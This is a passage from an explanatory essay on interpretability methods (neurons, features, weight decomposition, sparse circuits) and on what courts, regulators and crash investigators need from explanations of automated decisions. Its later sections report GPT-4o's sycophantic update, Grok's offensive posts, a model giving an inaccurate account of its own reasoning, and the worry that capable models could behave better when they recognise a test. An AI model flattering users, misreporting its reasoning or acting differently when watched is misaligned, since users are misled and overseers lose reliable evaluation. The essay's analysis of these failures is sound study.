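The main test was whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama-3.1-8B should prefer "does" to "do", even though "managers" is closer. If m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, the researchers measured how well a circuit preserves this preference with

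$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no neurons})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no neurons})}.$$

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average activation, and "circuit only" means that only the neurons outside the circuit are. If m is 5 for the whole model, 4.6 with the circuit only and 1 with no neurons, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 90%. The researchers also switched off the circuit and left the rest on, to check that the preference disappeared.

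About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The attention heads were still active, so these neurons didn't produce the result alone. But the set was as small as the smallest one the researchers could find using sparse-autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had an unusually large effect. On most of 50 similar questions, changing its activation could make the model answer with the state, such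 as "Texas", instead of the capital.

Neurons are also already part of the model, so there is no second network to train and no error term for what it fails to reproduce. But some of the labels were loose. One of the "Dallas" neurons, for example, responded mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results mean that new kinds of features should have to outperform neurons in a fair comparison, but the results don't settle the dispute over whether a neuron has a single function.

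### Dividing up the weights

Features and neurons both describe activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights instead. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta.$$

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in its input and writes another, u, to its output. The pieces don't have to correspond to neurons or attention heads. Training favours pieces that matter for as few tokens as possible. It also requires that removing any combination of the pieces a token doesn't need leave the model's output roughly the same, even when the combination is chosen to change the output as much as possible.

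That is a stricter test than the one that produced a tie in our XOR network. In that network, n₃ and n₄ work without the other two neurons, but adding back n₁ makes the network wrong on (1, 1). If we start with n₁ and n₂ instead, we can add back either or both of the other neurons and every answer stays correct. So n₁ and n₂ are the only smallest group that passes the stricter test.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the model used only about 10,000 in total and about 205 for a typical token. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use barely changed, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew with the dictionary. This is good evidence that the pieces don't split the way features do.

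Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model in which one attention head mostly attended to the previous token. They traced this behaviour to two pieces that stretched across several heads. Removing the interaction between the pieces greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to those tokens. Holding the one head responsible, as an investigator might have done, would therefore have been too narrow.

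The method isn't yet very accurate. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had reached after 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the most important circuits may be active on many tokens, while the method looks for pieces that matter on few.

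### Training a network to be simpler

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

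The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple coding tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detected any opening quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head in a later layer used the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type.

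This circuit was enough to do the task when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average value, and the model did badly without it. Even here, no single neuron was responsible, but a person could follow every step.

Another circuit detected whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore expected the model to lose track of nesting in long lists, and it did. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is.

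These sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Even in these small models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The team has also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one, but those results are preliminary.

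### Can a feature be responsible?

Holding a feature responsible has most of the same problems as holding a neuron responsible. A feature's activation depends on earlier parts of the network, just as the "Prize" neuron's did. Other routes may lead to the same answer, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A feature may also respond to things unrelated to its role on a particular prompt. One of the "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to the state's laws and government, which have nothing to do with the name of its capital.

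Features also add a problem, because the credit each one gets depends on the dictionary. Suppose a "Texas" feature adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and a "capital" feature adds 1. In a larger dictionary, five narrower features replace the "Texas" feature, and each adds 0.6. The "capital" feature now has the largest score of any feature, although nothing in the model has changed. The five "Texas" features still add 3 together, so a claim about the group would still hold. That fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that groups of directions are more reproducible than the individual features within them.

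Features can still be the better unit when they give a clearer description than neurons do, or when they lead researchers to an experiment they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. But the experiment has to be run on the original model, because features belong to a second network that only approximates it.

The Dallas example is convincing for this reason. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the original model's answer as we would expect if it used a two-step route. Arora and colleagues add some support, since they used a different unit and found a similar route in a different model. They had Lindsey and colleagues' groups in mind when they chose their 23 neurons, so the matching labels alone are weak evidence. The steering results are stronger evidence that both models work out the state before naming its capital, whichever unit we use to describe the process.

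## What do courts, regulators and accident investigators need to know?

Researchers usually choose which behaviour of a network to explain, but a refused applicant, a bank supervisor or a crash investigator starts from something that has already gone wrong. They need an explanation that helps them do something specific, such as contest the decision or prevent another crash. The main legal rules on explaining automated decisions require an account of which facts counted and how the decision was reached, and none requires anyone to identify a neuron or a layer.

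### A €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

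An Austrian court asked an expert what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

The court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.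 The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

A printout of every activation in a network would fail this test because it describes every step in detail. The number of a single neuron would be concise, but CK couldn't learn from it which of her data had affected the result.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. Technical evidence about a model's internals could reach a court this way, though the judgment doesn't require such evidence.

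The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it applies throughout the EU. It covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### A newer right with an awkward start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions in which a person relied on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

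AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

Applicants may still find the right hard to use. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The wording doesn't make clear whether a lender owes an explanation yet. A lender could argue from either provision that it doesn't. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, and that legislators chose not to change Article 86's date.

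### No more than four reasons

US lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

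The commentary gives two methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for everyone who applied. These invented scores, for a lender with a pass mark of 150, show how the two can differ:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
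|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 155 | 195 |

The main reason is the applicant's debts under the first method, where they scored 25 points below average, and the length of her credit history under the second, where it scored 35 points below. The lender may use either method under the rule, so the main reason depends on the choice of baseline, as attribution scores do.

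A neural network usually has no separate score for each factor, so the lender has to estimate what each contributed, and that estimate has all the limits of attribution. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a 2022 CFPB circular on complex algorithms said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular as withdrawn in May 2025, along with a later one about the forms lenders use. The withdrawal didn't end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

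It also survived a revision of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. Two lawsuits challenge the revision. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments in the first will continue until January 2027, and that lenders must follow the revised rule in the meantime. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that civil rights and community development groups filed the second in October.

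### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the chance that an applicant won't repay a loan, and automatically refuses anyone above 10%. Leila, who moved from abroad last year, leaves the length of her credit history blank on her application because all her records are in another country. The bank's software turns the blank into a zero, the network estimates a 14% chance that she won't repay, and the bank refuses her the loan.

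Leila needs to know whether the bank had her facts right and what would have changed its answer. In the US, "length of credit history" would probably be an acceptable reason, but she wouldn't learn from it that the bank had recorded 0 years. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested would be more useful: "We recorded 0 years of credit history. With 3 years, the estimate would have been 9%, and we would have approved the loan." She could then send the bank her foreign records and ask it to reconsider.

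A regulator needs to know whether this happened to other people. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 50,000 applicants left the same field blank, and the bank refused 1,200 of them. The regulator could have the bank rerun those 1,200 applications with the correct histories. If the bank would then approve 700, the software has kept hundreds of people from getting a loan, many of them probably recent immigrants. Before July 2026, that unequal effect could itself have counted against the bank under Regulation B. Now a regulator enforcing that rule would need evidence that the bank treated people differently because of where they came from.

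The regulator also needs to check that the bank's stated reasons are true. It can change one fact at a time and see whether the estimate moves as the bank's letters imply. Bank supervisors also look at how a lender tests and oversees its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier US guidance on this in April. According to a passage quoted in American Banker, it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance should still cover the network at Leila's bank, which only estimates a probability, but apparently not a chatbot that decided on loans.

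The bank's engineer has to find something to fix, and looking inside the network might help. The engineer compares Leila's application with a copy that lists three years of credit history, and finds that most of the difference between the two estimates passes through one hidden neuron. Switching that neuron off lowers Leila's estimate from 14% to 9%. But the neuron is also active for people who really have no credit history, so removing it could make the network misjudge them. The better repair is to stop the software from turning blanks into zeros and to retrain the network with a separate value for "unknown". The neuron was a useful clue, but the engineer might have found the zero sooner by reading the record the network received.

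### From one root cause to several

Accident investigators have also had to decide how far back an explanation should go. In a traditional investigation, they work backwards from the accident, asking why each event happened, until they reach a broken part or a person's mistake. This can be a good way to find a worn-out bolt, but it works less well when several small problems combine.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), using the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Perrow argued that we should expect such accidents in systems that are both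 complex, so that failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even if no part fails. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as the landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had made sure that they worked safely together. Investigators who use Leveson's method look for the controls that should have kept the system safe, from the software up to managers and regulators, and try to find out why they didn't.

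In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, describes organisations that gradually move towards disaster through many small decisions, each of which seemed reasonable to the people making it. He thinks an operator's mistake should be the starting point of an investigation. He also argues that investigators construct a cause by deciding where to stop looking.

If a report lists everything that contributed, nobody may be held accountable, and a list of forty factors may be as useless as a printout of forty thousand activations. Investigators can reduce this risk by concentrating on the factors that someone can change.

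### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with a self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

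The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within the limits of its braking system. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking only to reduce the force of an impact, and relied on the operator to act. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

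Part of the problem was in the system's design, so someone looking for a responsible component could miss it by examining only the one that failed to recognise a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The software also ignored an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, which made it harder to predict where Herzberg was going.

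The NTSB treated such errors as normal for a system still under development, so it asked why nothing else had compensated for them. Uber had switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had also done too little to assess risks, supervise its operators or keep them attentive while the car drove itself. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

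All of these are contributing factors, but the NTSB still gave a single "probable cause", which is that the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. To prevent another crash, though, the NTSB made six recommendations about safety plans, permits and management, addressed to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities and Uber. It did not recommend changing the part of the software that classified pedestrians.

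The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors, who do assign blame, decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

This outcome resembles a pattern that Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

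The idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. The operator had one of the least powerful roles in the project, and the NTSB calls long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation. But she had some control, because the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Blaming a neuron could similarly protect a company by making its decisions about testing or staffing look like a technical fault.

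### How AI companies have explained failures

AI companies sometimes publish their own accounts of what went wrong with a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the model's training, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. For example, the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

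OpenAI also looked at how the update had got through its checks. Automated tests and trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its explanation covers both the combination of changes and the controls that should have caught it, an approach that would be familiar to an investigator trained by Leveson.

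xAI found simpler causes. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI blamed an update to software outside the language model, which had brought back old instructions. To find out which sentences mattered, its engineers removed instructions and watched how the replies changed. This was ablation, but applied to the prompt and not to the network.

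Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. The bugs overlapped and affected different users in different ways, which made them hard to tell apart.

In a less serious case in 2026, OpenAI explained in *Where the Goblins Came From* why its models had started mentioning goblins and similar creatures so often. The company traced the mentions mainly to the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward had favoured answers that included them. The mentions then spread to answers that didn't use that personality.

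These companies traced the problems to rewards, training data, instructions and ordinary software, and none blamed a neuron or a layer. This is partly because a company naturally starts with its records of what it changed and when, and undoing a change is often the quickest repair. The training behind GPT-4o's sycophancy must have altered the model's weights, but OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which ones. The companies were also investigating themselves, and outsiders can't easily check whether they left anything out.

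### When answers can't be trusted

Some researchers think evidence from inside a model will matter much more in future. Leila's regulator can run the bank's network thousands of times, and the network can't distinguish a test from a real application. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, so its test outputs would no longer show what it does at other times.

A model's own account of its reasons may not help investigators. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then to explain how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The attribution graph instead showed one route estimating the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model may have had no access to its own method, so it wasn't necessarily lying, but an investigator who relied on its explanation would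 have been wrong about how it reached the answer.

Companies' explanations can be unreliable too. The score that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK contradicted the refusal, and the Austrian court saw clear signs that the company had given her false information. A court could check that explanation against the formula. A large network's formula is also available in principle, but nobody can read it, so checking a disputed explanation might require experiments on the network's internals.

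Internal evidence could also give an early warning. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions in language models' activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and showed that shifts along these directions during training predict changes in behaviour. A developer could check for such shifts before releasing an update like the one to GPT-4o. Access to a model's internals and training data seems to have helped the teams that looked for its hidden objective.

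This is a good argument for giving investigators access, but a weaker one for expecting them to find a single responsible part. The useful evidence in these studies came from directions and groups of features, and researchers had to check it by experiment. Finding a direction for sycophancy also wouldn't explain why OpenAI's training had strengthened sycophancy or why OpenAI had no test for it.

Under the amended AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain them, and it can appoint independent experts to help. The Act doesn't specify what those explanations must contain, so the AI Office could ask for a list of the main factors in one case and for experiments on the network's activations in another.
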